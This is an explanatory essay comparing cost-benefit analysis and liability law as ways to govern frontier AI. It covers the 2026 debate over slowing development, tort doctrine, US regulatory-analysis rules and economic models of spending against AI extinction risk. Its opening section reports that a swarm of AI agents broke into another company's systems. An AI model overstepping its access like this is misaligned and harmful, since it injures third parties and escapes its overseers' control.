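# Should system-wide welfare analysis or case-by-case legal review set the rules for frontier AI?

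## The two methods and the choice between them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. Governments have two broad methods for deciding what the makers of these models may do. In welfare analysis, officials add up each policy's gains and losses for everyone affected and prefer the policy with the best total. In case-by-case legal review, courts decide in each dispute whether a party broke a legal duty and what remedy follows, and general rules develop from the verdicts and settlements. Governments have applied both methods to cars, aircraft and medicines for decades. How to divide the work between them is still unsettled for frontier AI, and the heads of the largest AI companies argued about it in public in September 2026.

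### The dispute of September 2026

On September 12 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up, and said this did not mean halting training. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* gives two reasons for the appeal: AI systems had begun to help improve themselves, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

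The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the plan's three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to bring authoritarian ones into the arrangement. The second step is legally awkward because competition law forbids many agreements among rivals to hold back a product. Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver, as Miller (2026) notes in *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the call within hours. About a week later, Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI.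 They alleged an unlawful agreement to slow AI, with the companies' public statements as their evidence.

On September 15 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered that each company already had enough reason to act alone. According to CNA, he argued that a lab that neglects alignment, the work of making models do what people intend, will fall behind its competitors, and that a lab whose models cause harm will face "significant" liability. As evidence, he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse agent to strengthen the agent's security. The argument from competition depends on customers. Zuckerberg wrote in a post that people will not want agents that ignore what they ask (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe*). Customers can punish a product that fails them, but they have much less reason to punish one that serves them well and harms somebody else,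 as an agent might by breaking into a third company's servers to finish its task. Where outsiders are harmed, Zuckerberg's argument therefore depends almost entirely on liability.

Liability can also be slow. CNA notes that weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims by US states that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. The sum is large enough to worry any company, but the former antitrust regulator Lina Khan warns in *Slippery slop* that almost a decade passed between the start of Meta's experiments in self-governance, around 2018, and the jury trials that revealed it had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

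Two days after Zuckerberg's post, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, objected to treating liability and regulation as alternatives. Marcus was answering the investor Joe Lonsdale, whose attack on regulation David Sacks had circulated, but the reply applies to Zuckerberg as well. Marcus agreed that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but argued that this doesn't settle whether they should also be regulated. He quoted the businessman Mark Cuban's point that even a policy of liability requires passing new laws for AI or working out how the old ones apply. Marcus concluded that liability is pointless without suitable regulation, which seems too strong, because Khan reports that several judges have already let suits against AI companies go forward under existing law.

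Both camps accept liability law, so their positions were closer than the quarrel suggested. They disagree about whether anyone should have the power to stop a developer before harm occurs. Judge Glock of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank (Judge is a first name here), wants to rely mainly on existing liability law. But in remarks reproduced in Townhall's *Here's What a Conservative Approach to AI Regulation Could Look Like* (2026), Glock declined to call it the only way to deal with harms from AI companies. In a second essay, at the end of November, Amodei asked for "regulation in addition to existing product liability rules, not either alone". Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes this line with approval. Amodei added that a company that complies with a safety statute should still be open to lawsuits.

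### Timing and scope

The phrase "liability versus regulation" combines two distinctions, one of timing and one of scope. Lawyers call a measure ex ante if it applies before harm occurs, as testing, licensing and standards do, and ex post if it applies afterwards, as damages and penalties do. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) puts this choice of timing first among seven factors that shape the design of an AI law. Scope is whether the person deciding adds up the effects on everyone or looks at what one party did to another. Timing and scope vary independently, which gives four combinations.

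| | Total effects on everyone | Effects on particular people |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm | Impact analysis of a licensing rule | Court order against one release |
| After harm | Tax on measured harm | Damages suit |

The first example is licensing. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that frontier models undergo rigorous testing, as cars, aircraft and drugs do, and that government block or reverse the release of those that fail, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). An agency analysing the impact of such a rule would estimate what the tests cost, what people lose while they wait for useful models, and how much harm the rule prevents. It would then compare the total with the totals for other rules and for no rule at all. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises the November version of the proposal as letting government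 stop a release, or even internal training, when the risk is unacceptable. A legislature could adopt that standard without doing such an analysis.

A court can also act before harm occurs. Suppose a hospital learns that a company is about to release a model that can reliably break into the hospital's patient records. The hospital could ask a judge for an injunction, an order forbidding the release until the company fixes the problem. The judge would hear evidence about one model and one threatened party. American judges also consider the public interest before they grant such an order, so they give some weight to total welfare, but nobody has to work out the best policy for all models.

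Under a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, an agency waits for harm, measures it and charges the developer that amount. The tax is meant to make companies pay for their externalities, the costs that fall on people who did not choose the activity. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview about using tort law against AI disasters, treats such taxes as an alternative to lawsuits. Victims do not have to sue, but they receive the money only if the statute provides for it.

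Damages suits are the most familiar of the four. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of Character.AI's role-playing chatbot, died by suicide. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* Garcia's claim concerned one boy and one product, so she did not have to show that chatbots do teenagers more harm than good overall. Nor could the companies have defended themselves by showing that chatbots do more good than harm.

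People conflate timing and scope because most existing law sits at two opposite corners of the table. The law professor Margot Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, describes those corners as risk regulation and liability. Under risk regulation, an expert agency usually acts in advance to increase benefits and reduce harms for the population as a whole. Liability gives individuals recourse after they are injured. Kaminski sees why legislators turned to risk regulation for AI. The harms often spread across a whole society, claimants have trouble tracing causes, injured people have trouble organising, and some harms are still only risks.

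A regulator who sets out to reduce a technology's risks has usually already accepted that people will use it, and asks only how to make it better. Kaminski argues that this approach deals poorly with injuries to autonomy, dignity, privacy and equality, which are hard to quantify. However, Kaminski does not draw a sharp line between risk regulation and liability, and holds that well-designed risk regulation should include elements of liability.

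Separating timing from scope makes it easier to see what a given argument supports. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for harm afterwards, and that nobody can pay for a catastrophe. If that is right, somebody must act before the harm, but the argument does not settle whether they should weigh everyone's benefits or ask only whether a release endangers other people's rights. Kaminski's point about dignity concerns scope, and it would count against a tax on measured harm as much as against a licence. The economist Steven Shavell's comparison of liability with regulation is mainly about timing, since Shavell judges both by total welfare. Legislators can also act both before and after harm, as California's did in SB 53 with safety plans and incident reports.

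### What a claimant has to prove

Most damages suits over physical injury rest on tort, the law of civil wrongs for which an injured person can sue for money or for an order to stop. In Glock's example, a company's truck hits someone, and the company must pay for that person's medical bills and lost work. Judges made much of this law by deciding cases, and they can revise it, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy points out in a discussion of AI and defamation. Case-by-case review produces general rules because a judge's answer to a new question becomes a precedent for later cases. Lawyers disagree about how well this will work for AI. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argues that judges lack the technical expertise and that the norms of AI are too new for existing tort law. LawAI, a legal research institute, replies that Frazier understates the limits of federal regulation and that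 liability is the most suitable tool for many AI risks.

In an ordinary case, the claimant must establish duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a user describes chest pain to a chatbot, reads that it is probably indigestion, stays at home and dies of a heart attack, and the user's family sues.

The family must first show that the chatbot's maker owed the user a duty of care. Manufacturers of physical goods owe this duty to the people who use them, but publishers often do not owe it to their readers. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* describes a case from 1988, in which two foragers relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their suit against the publisher because the judges feared that liability would inhibit people from sharing ideas. The family's claim therefore depends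 heavily on whether a chatbot's answer is more like a physical product or more like that encyclopedia.

Breach means the maker fell short of reasonable care. It may have skipped a test that would have shown how often the model misses heart attacks, or left out a warning. Causation means this failure led to the death. If the user would have stayed at home whatever the screen showed, or would have died in hospital anyway, the claim fails however careless the maker was.

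Damage means an actual loss, and the Hugging Face break-in shows why this requirement matters. Glock says there is no tort case without actual damages. *Product liability*, a DT Next editorial, says that companies whose systems an AI has hacked can sue. The two are consistent if the hacked company can prove a loss, such as the cost of investigating and repairing its systems. A near miss that caused no loss, however alarming, would not support a negligence claim. Khan wants state and federal enforcers to act on the break-in, and they can often seek penalties without proving that anyone lost money.

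The family claims negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they would not have to prove that the maker failed to take such care. They would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the death, but the maker could not defend itself by showing how carefully it had tested. The editorial gives the example of a pet tiger. If it bites a neighbour, the owner pays, however well the owner trained and guarded it. Courts and legislatures have applied this standard to toxic chemicals, nuclear plants and, in the early days of flight, aircraft.

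The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) recommends strict liability because it would move the risk from society to the companies that expect the revenue. Amodei's second essay keeps to a standard of reasonable care. There is a case for the stricter rule in an industry that does not yet know how to make its models reliable, since "reasonable" care may not prevent much harm. But The Volokh Conspiracy raises the concern that, even under negligence, juries may side with the injured person and find the best possible design unreasonable, and companies may then withdraw useful features. Strict liability would go further and make a company pay for errors that no design could avoid.

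### An invented medical example

In a hypothetical case, a model answers medical questions for 10 million people. In one year it prevents 1,000 deaths, mostly by sending people to a doctor in time, and causes 100, mostly by reassuring people who should have gone. Its maker earns $600 million from the service that year, before paying any damages. Each life counts as $10 million, roughly the value US agencies assign to preventing one expected death.

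| | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths averted | 1,000 | $10 billion |
| Deaths caused | 100 | $1 billion |
| Net deaths averted | 900 | $9 billion |
| Maker's earnings | | $600 million |

The model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving the average user's life during the year and a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending it. In money, that is an expected benefit of $1,000 and an expected harm of $100, while the maker earns $60. The figures leave out convenience, savings on doctors' fees and injuries short of death. They also rest on the optimistic assumption that someone can count both the deaths prevented and the deaths caused. Nobody can observe a prevented death, so researchers would have to estimate the 1,000 by comparing users with similar people who did not use the model. The 100 deaths caused are easier to identify individually, because a family may have the conversation on a phone.

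Real disputes already resemble the invented case. FIRE cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, including a suit by a Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a pulmonary embolism. *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, published in The Argument, would require strong evidence that AI was making things worse before restricting its use as a cheap way to check for serious illness, but still supports people's ability to sue. These views are compatible because the first concerns AI's overall effect and the second concerns the person harmed. They can conflict over how much the maker must pay. Under negligence, the maker in that case would owe damages only for the deaths that reasonable care would have prevented. If it had to pay $10 million for each of the 100 deaths, it would owe $400 million more than it earns and might shut down a service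 that saves 900 more people than it kills.

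## How a welfare analysis of an AI rule is done

The medical model in the invented example is worth $9 billion a year compared with having no such model. Regulators rarely choose between allowing a model and having none. They are more likely to ask whether the maker should test the model more thoroughly or warn its users, and then an analyst has to estimate how each rule would change the number of deaths the model prevents (1,000) and the number it causes (100).

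### The steps of the calculation

US agencies follow Circular A-4, a manual from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023) outlines the manual roughly in the order an analyst works, beginning with the baseline.

The baseline is a forecast of what will happen without the new rule, which may differ from what is happening now. Suppose the maker would improve its model anyway, cutting the deaths the model causes from 100 to 70. The analysis should not count those 30 lives as a benefit of a rule that takes effect at the same time. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume here that nothing would change without a rule.

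The agency next lists the alternatives, including doing nothing. It might require a warning screen, make the company test each new version on records of real emergencies, or ban medical answers altogether. If it compares its preferred rule only with doing nothing, it can miss a cheaper rule that works better.

The analyst then predicts how the company and its users will respond. A company that must pass an emergency test will probably make its model more cautious, so the model will send more people to a doctor, some of whom need to go. Other users will tire of the advice and stop asking, including a few whose lives the model would have saved. The table uses invented figures for one year and again values each life at $10 million.

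| Rule | Deaths caused by the model that the rule prevents | Deaths the model no longer averts | Compliance cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Warning screen | 15 | 3 | $5 million | $115 million |
| Emergency testing | 40 | 20 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Ban | 100 | 1,000 | $0 | −$9 billion |

The $10 million is the value of a statistical life. Economists infer it from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death, or from the extra wages they demand for small increases. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This doesn't imply that any of them would accept certain death for $10 million. People also disagree about whether it is moral for officials to add up lives this way.

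Effects in later years count for less because analysts discount them. With B for benefits, C for costs, t for the year and r for the discount rate, the formula for net benefit is:

NB = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Σ means that the analyst adds up the results for every year. In the medical service's first year, t is zero, so nothing is discounted and the formula reduces to the earlier $10 billion − $1 billion, less other costs such as the electricity and staff needed to run the service. The fees that users pay the maker are a transfer and drop out of the total, because they make users poorer and the maker richer by the same amount.

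The last step is to change the uncertain numbers and see whether the ranking holds. In the table, the warning screen ranks narrowly above emergency testing. But if testing drove away fewer users and only 10 of them died as a result, it would be worth $200 million and would rank well above the screen. With 35 such deaths, testing would do more harm than good. The choice depends on how many people die because they stop asking a more cautious chatbot for advice, which is probably the hardest figure in the table to estimate. An honest analyst would report this dependence instead of a single total.

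### What US agencies have to do

President Reagan ordered agencies in 1981 to regulate only where the benefits outweighed the costs. President Clinton replaced that order in 1993 with the slightly looser Executive Order 12866, which acknowledges that some effects are hard to quantify. It asks for "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs", as quoted in OMB's *Draft Circular A-4* (2023). The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a branch of OMB, reviews the more important rules. One test of importance is an effect on the economy of at least $100 million a year, according to OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026). A federal agency's AI rule could easily meet that test.

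The Clinton order is still in force. OIRA was listing rules under it in July 2026, and in November two scholars at the Tax Law Center, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant, were still asking for tax and benefit programmes to be exempt from the analysis. They argue, in a passage quoted by Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, that the required method leaves out the distributional goals behind such rules. This is because the method cancels out transfers, as described above, and so misses the purpose of a rule meant to move money from one group to another. An AI rule that made developers pay displaced workers would have the same problem.

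OMB issued a new version of Circular A-4 on November 9, 2023. In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and bring back the version of September 17, 2003 (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025, section 6). The two versions differ most visibly in their discount rates. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that the 2003 version told agencies to use both 3% and 7%, while the 2023 version used 2%, falling gradually to 1.1% for effects in the late 2100s. At 2%, preventing a death 30 years from now is worth about $5.5 million today. At 3% it is worth $4.1 million, and at 7% only $1.3 million. The choice of rate matters a great deal for slow harms and less for dangers expected within a decade.

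Agencies are still formally required to analyse their rules, but the Trump administration has weakened that requirement in practice. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, describe how the January 2025 order makes agencies repeal ten rules for each new one, with savings that more than offset the new rule's cost. To adopt the emergency-testing rule, for example, an agency would have to find more than $100 million of savings elsewhere, and the 40 deaths the rule prevents would not count towards that total because the test excludes benefits. An October 2025 memo then cut OIRA's review of deregulatory rules from 90 days to 28, or 14 if an agency considers the old rule plainly unlawful. Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) that the memo in effect directs reviewers to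 ignore evidence that a repeal would be costly.

Practice also varies by agency. In April 2026, the Department of Transportation finalised a rule requiring its rulemakings to include either a cost-benefit analysis or a reasoned explanation of why one is unwarranted, according to National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). In January 2026, by contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of a rule on emissions from gas turbines. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency's reason was that the old figures conveyed more certainty than the science supported. The article adds that the change does not alter the legal test, because the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set standards without weighing industry's costs against monetised health benefits.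 Fraas and colleagues object that readers now see businesses' savings in dollars but illness and early death described only in words. The objection seems right, because an agency that is uncertain about a benefit can publish a wide range, whereas readers can easily treat a missing figure as zero.

### California's assessment of its automated-decision rules

An AI rule can produce the same lopsided result without anybody intending it. California requires its agencies to assess the economic impact of major regulations, and the California Privacy Protection Agency did so for a package it adopted in 2025. Businesses that use automated decision-making technology, meaning software that replaces human judgement in important decisions such as hiring and lending, must tell people when they use it and, in many cases, let them opt out. The package also covers risk assessments and cybersecurity audits.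 The package is not a frontier AI rule, because it applies to ordinary business software as well as AI.

The agency first estimated that the whole package would cost California businesses about $3.5 billion in its first year. Business groups, led by the state's Chamber of Commerce, said the estimate was too low and the benefits were speculative. The agency then narrowed the rules, partly by covering only software that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision, and its estimate fell to roughly $1.2 billion. Labour and privacy groups complained that the narrower definition would let employers avoid the rules by adding a token human reviewer.

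Most of the benefits that the agency valued in money came from reduced cybercrime, which is mainly a benefit of the audits. The agency described how people gain from knowing that software rejected their job application, or from being able to contest the decision, but it put no figure on these benefits. The total for the package is therefore little help in judging whether the automated-decision rules are worth having. The missing figure also makes those rules an easy target for cuts, since removing the rules saves a known sum and gives up a benefit of unknown size.

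### How much to spend against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has applied the method to a much larger harm, the possibility that AI kills everyone. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in lost economic activity to limit the disease. Many AI experts put the risk from AI higher than 0.3%. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Jones gives the comparison limited weight and concedes that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount to spend on Covid.

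The comparison shows that lost output counts as spending. Most of the 4% was output that people didn't produce because they stayed at home. By the same logic, a slowdown in AI development that delayed 1% of GDP would count as spending 1% of GDP on safety, just as a research budget of that size would.

Jones then uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, which is more than average US GDP per person for a year (about $85,000). But the $100,000 buys protection for the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, and people could pay it gradually. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, the payments come to something like 5–10% of income a year. The figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that the money removes the whole risk.

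To allow for spending that only partly works, Jones builds a model with one representative person who has income y and divides it between consumption c and safety spending x. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is well-being from consumption now, V is the value of the rest of life, β discounts the future and δ(x) is the probability of extinction, which falls as x rises. The person should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would have done through consumption. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this condition becomes

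s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's cautious guess is 0.01. The risk is 1%, and the value of life is $10 million, or about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP.

The full version also models how spending reduces the risk. In the main case, no amount of spending can remove half of the 1% risk, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the remainder. The danger arrives after ten years, and future generations are given no weight. Even so, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

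| Change to the main case | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of it | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

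When spending is more effective, the bill falls from 15.8% to 12.5% because the spending removes most of the risk early, leaving less to reduce with further money.

The best amount of spending stays above 5% in all these variations, but it can drop to zero if even the first dollar does too little good. Jones gives an approximate test for this, which multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the value of the removable risk in years of GDP. If the result is below 1, the best amount is zero. The main case gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3, and the best policy would be to spend nothing.

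Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The risk ranged evenly from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs where the best level was zero fell to about 13%. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year and that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

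That modest version of the conclusion is better supported than the 8.1% average, which depends on ranges that Jones chose. Nobody has measured how much of the risk spending a year's GDP would remove. At 8.1%, the United States would spend about $2.5 trillion a year, and it is hard to see how safety research could use that much money well so soon. Every method of making rules for AI has to deal with unknown probabilities. Still, to defend very low spending within the model, someone has to specify either that the risk is well below 1% or that money can do little to reduce it.

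### The value of extra consumption

The 2025 paper takes the development of AI as given. In an earlier paper, "The A.I. Dilemma", Jones asked whether people should accept the risk at all. As Jones describes it, the question was what chance of killing everyone would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. The Digital Speaker's *AI*, a short summary of Jones's work, reports that people might accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe for a 50-fold rise in income. That chance comes from a 1% annual risk over 40 years.

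This result depends on how much good the extra income does. The reasoning is easiest to follow in a stripped-down version. Let present consumption be c = 1 and suppose that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. Here are two standard formulas for a person's well-being:

6 + ln c

7 − 1/c

Both formulas equal 6 today and give nearly the same result for a small rise in income, but their results differ for large rises. Under the first formula, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, while under the second, well-being can approach 7 but never reach it.

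Under the first formula, a 50-fold rise in consumption raises well-being to 9.9. People have a two-thirds chance of surviving to enjoy it, so the gamble is worth about 6.6, more than the 6 they have now. Under the second formula, well-being rises only to 6.98 and the gamble is worth about 4.7, so people should refuse it. With this formula, they should refuse any risk of death above one in seven, even for unlimited wealth, because they can gain at most one unit and could lose six.

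The gap is just as wide if people can halt AI development whenever they like and keep the income they have reached. Someone who follows the first formula would continue for about 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. Someone who follows the second would stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

Data on pay and spending can help analysts choose between the formulas for ordinary changes in income. But nobody has lived through a 50-fold rise in consumption in 40 years, so there is little evidence about the large changes for which the formulas diverge. An analyst who picked the first formula for convenience would have approved a gamble that fails decisively under the second, and a reader who saw only the final total might never notice that the result depended on that choice. The later paper uses the second formula.

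Jones reports that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. An extra decade of life does not lose value as people get richer the way an extra car does, so even someone who follows the second formula might accept a substantial risk of death from AI in exchange for cures for cancer and heart disease. An analysis of a slowdown therefore has to count the patients who would die waiting for a treatment.

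### What governments spend on asteroids

Judith Chevalier, an economist who wrote a published comment on Jones's 2025 paper, calls "incontrovertible" its central conclusion that society should be investing significantly to prevent extinction from AI. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, is less sure that the value of a statistical life is the right measure. Economists derive it from cases such as car and aircraft safety, in which some people die and everyone else lives on. To apply it to extinction, Jones has to assume that the loss of all human life is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual losses, but people may not value extinction that way.

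Chevalier tests this against spending on asteroids, which can also destroy a city or a civilisation. NASA showed in 2022, with its DART mission, that it could deflect one. By Chevalier's rough calculation, US spending on planetary defence has halved a risk to the American population of about 2.4 in a million per year. Over ten years, that is a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000, or about 4,000 expected lives saved among 340 million people, at a cost of at most $3 billion. The government therefore behaved as though each life were worth around $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for someone ten years from now.

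The calculation is rough, as Chevalier admits. It assumes that each dollar of asteroid defence buys as much safety as the last, and it counts only ten years of a reduction in risk that may be permanent. Counting more years would make the implied value of a life even lower. Public indifference cannot explain the low spending, since 60% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority and only 9% thought NASA should not do it at all.

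Perhaps people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths. Chevalier also offers a simpler explanation, that the public finds very small probabilities hard to judge and so puts little pressure on politicians. If so, the asteroid figures reflect a mistake that governments should not repeat when they set spending on AI. Chevalier accepts that Jones's numbers may be right about what governments ought to spend if extinction is as bad as the sum of its deaths. In that case, the asteroid figures are a warning that actual spending may fall short.

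Chevalier's other objection concerns who receives the benefit. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. If American spending prevents an AI catastrophe, the whole world benefits, so other countries can leave the United States to pay. If the United States slowed its AI companies, poorer countries that badly want the economic gains might even take more risks and speed up theirs, undoing some of the safety Americans had paid for. Jones's model cannot represent this because it contains only one person, who pays all the costs and receives all the benefits.

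This affects the first steps of a US agency's analysis, because the agency has to decide whether lives saved abroad count and has to include foreign governments when it forecasts how people will respond. Chevalier does not estimate how large the foreign response would be. Until someone does, Jones's figures are a better guide to what a united world should spend than to what one country should.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

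Companies also respond to one another. At least two firms usually work on a hospital's AI product. One builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it, for instance to summarise doctors' notes. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) used game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to study what happens when a government sets a minimum safety level for only one of these firms.

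In the simplest version, the model maker first chooses how much safety to build in, and the second firm can then add more. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the firms share the revenue. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so each added unit costs more than the last. If the firms split the revenue equally and have the same costs, the formulas give these results, in arbitrary units.

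| Rule | Safety from model maker | Safety of final product | Model maker's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for second firm only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for model maker and 1 for final product | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, each firm contributes 0.25 and the product's safety reaches 0.50. Adding a legal minimum of 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe, even though it exceeded that level without the rule. The model maker knows that the second firm must reach 0.49 regardless of what the model maker contributes, so the model maker contributes nothing and saves the expense. The second firm then has to supply all 0.49 itself, which uses up almost all of its profit, but it stays in business because a tiny profit is better than none.

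The loss can be larger than in this example. With the same costs and an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 leads the model maker to stop contributing, and the product's safety then settles at the legal minimum. At worst, when the minimum is close to 0.375, the product loses a quarter of its safety. Below 0.375, the model maker earns more by behaving as it did before, so the rule has no effect. Above 0.50, the rule cannot backfire, because any product that reaches the market must be safer than before, but a very high minimum can lead the firms to abandon the product. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms get a share of the revenue, some weak minimum of this kind backfires.

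In the last row of the table, the government sets standards for both firms. Safety doubles and both firms earn more than without regulation. A promise between the firms would not have achieved this, because once the model maker had invested 0.50, the second firm would have made more money by adding only 0.25. The law makes the promise credible, which may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation, although firms can also ask for rules to burden smaller competitors.

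A June 2025 revision of the paper extends the result to products with two qualities, safety and performance. Laufer and colleagues found that a rule can also backfire when it covers both firms, if most of the burden falls on the second firm, but never when it covers only the model maker. They solved 105,651 combinations of minimum standards for one set of costs and found both harmful rules and rules that benefited everyone.

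The model leaves out harm to bystanders, because its firms care about safety only insofar as customers pay for it. It also leaves out lawsuits. A model maker that expected to pay damages for a careless design would have a reason to keep investing in safety even if the second firm had to meet the standard. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a plain-language account in Fast Company Middle East, Laufer cautions that the model does not measure any existing law and cannot show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best. The table proves that a weak rule can reduce safety, but learning how often this happens would require studying real companies.

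A lawsuit would be a poor way to find out whether a rule had made AI products less safe on average. Suppose the software for doctors' notes omits an allergy and a patient dies. The family sues the firm that sold the software, and the firm shows that it met the legal standard and spent more on safety than it did before the rule. If they also sue the model maker, their lawyers may discover that the company cut its safety budget. But the court would still be asking whether that company took reasonable care and whether its failure caused this death. Measuring the rule's average effect would require comparing many products with an estimate of how safe they would have been without the rule.

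## What a court decides in a single case

A jury in the missed-allergy case would have to decide what reasonable care required of the firms involved. Judges and jurors ask what a careful person would have done in the defendant's place, because negligence law doesn't list the precautions every company must take. American lawyers often explain this test with a formula from a case about a sunken barge.

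### The Hand test

On January 4, 1944, the barge *Anna C* lay at a pier in New York harbour with a cargo of flour. Two men from a tug, which had come to move another barge, adjusted the ropes that held the *Anna C* and the five barges outside it. Soon afterwards the ropes gave way, and the wind and tide carried all six barges down the river. The *Anna C* struck a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in it. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, and the barge sank with its cargo. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose.

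The barge's owner, the Conners company, wanted the companies behind the tug to pay for all the damage to its barge. They replied that Conners was partly to blame for leaving it unattended. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, approached the question with three quantities. P is the probability that the barge will break away, L is the loss if it does, and B is the burden of adequate precautions. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

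B < P × L.

In other words, people must take a precaution when it costs less than the harm they can expect it to prevent.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He observed that the danger rises in a storm or a crowded harbour, but also that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", so the burden included the worker's loss of freedom to go ashore as well as the wages for staying. He concluded only that Conners should have had somebody on board during daylight working hours, given the short January days and the wartime traffic in the harbour. He left open whether a barge needed anyone at night.

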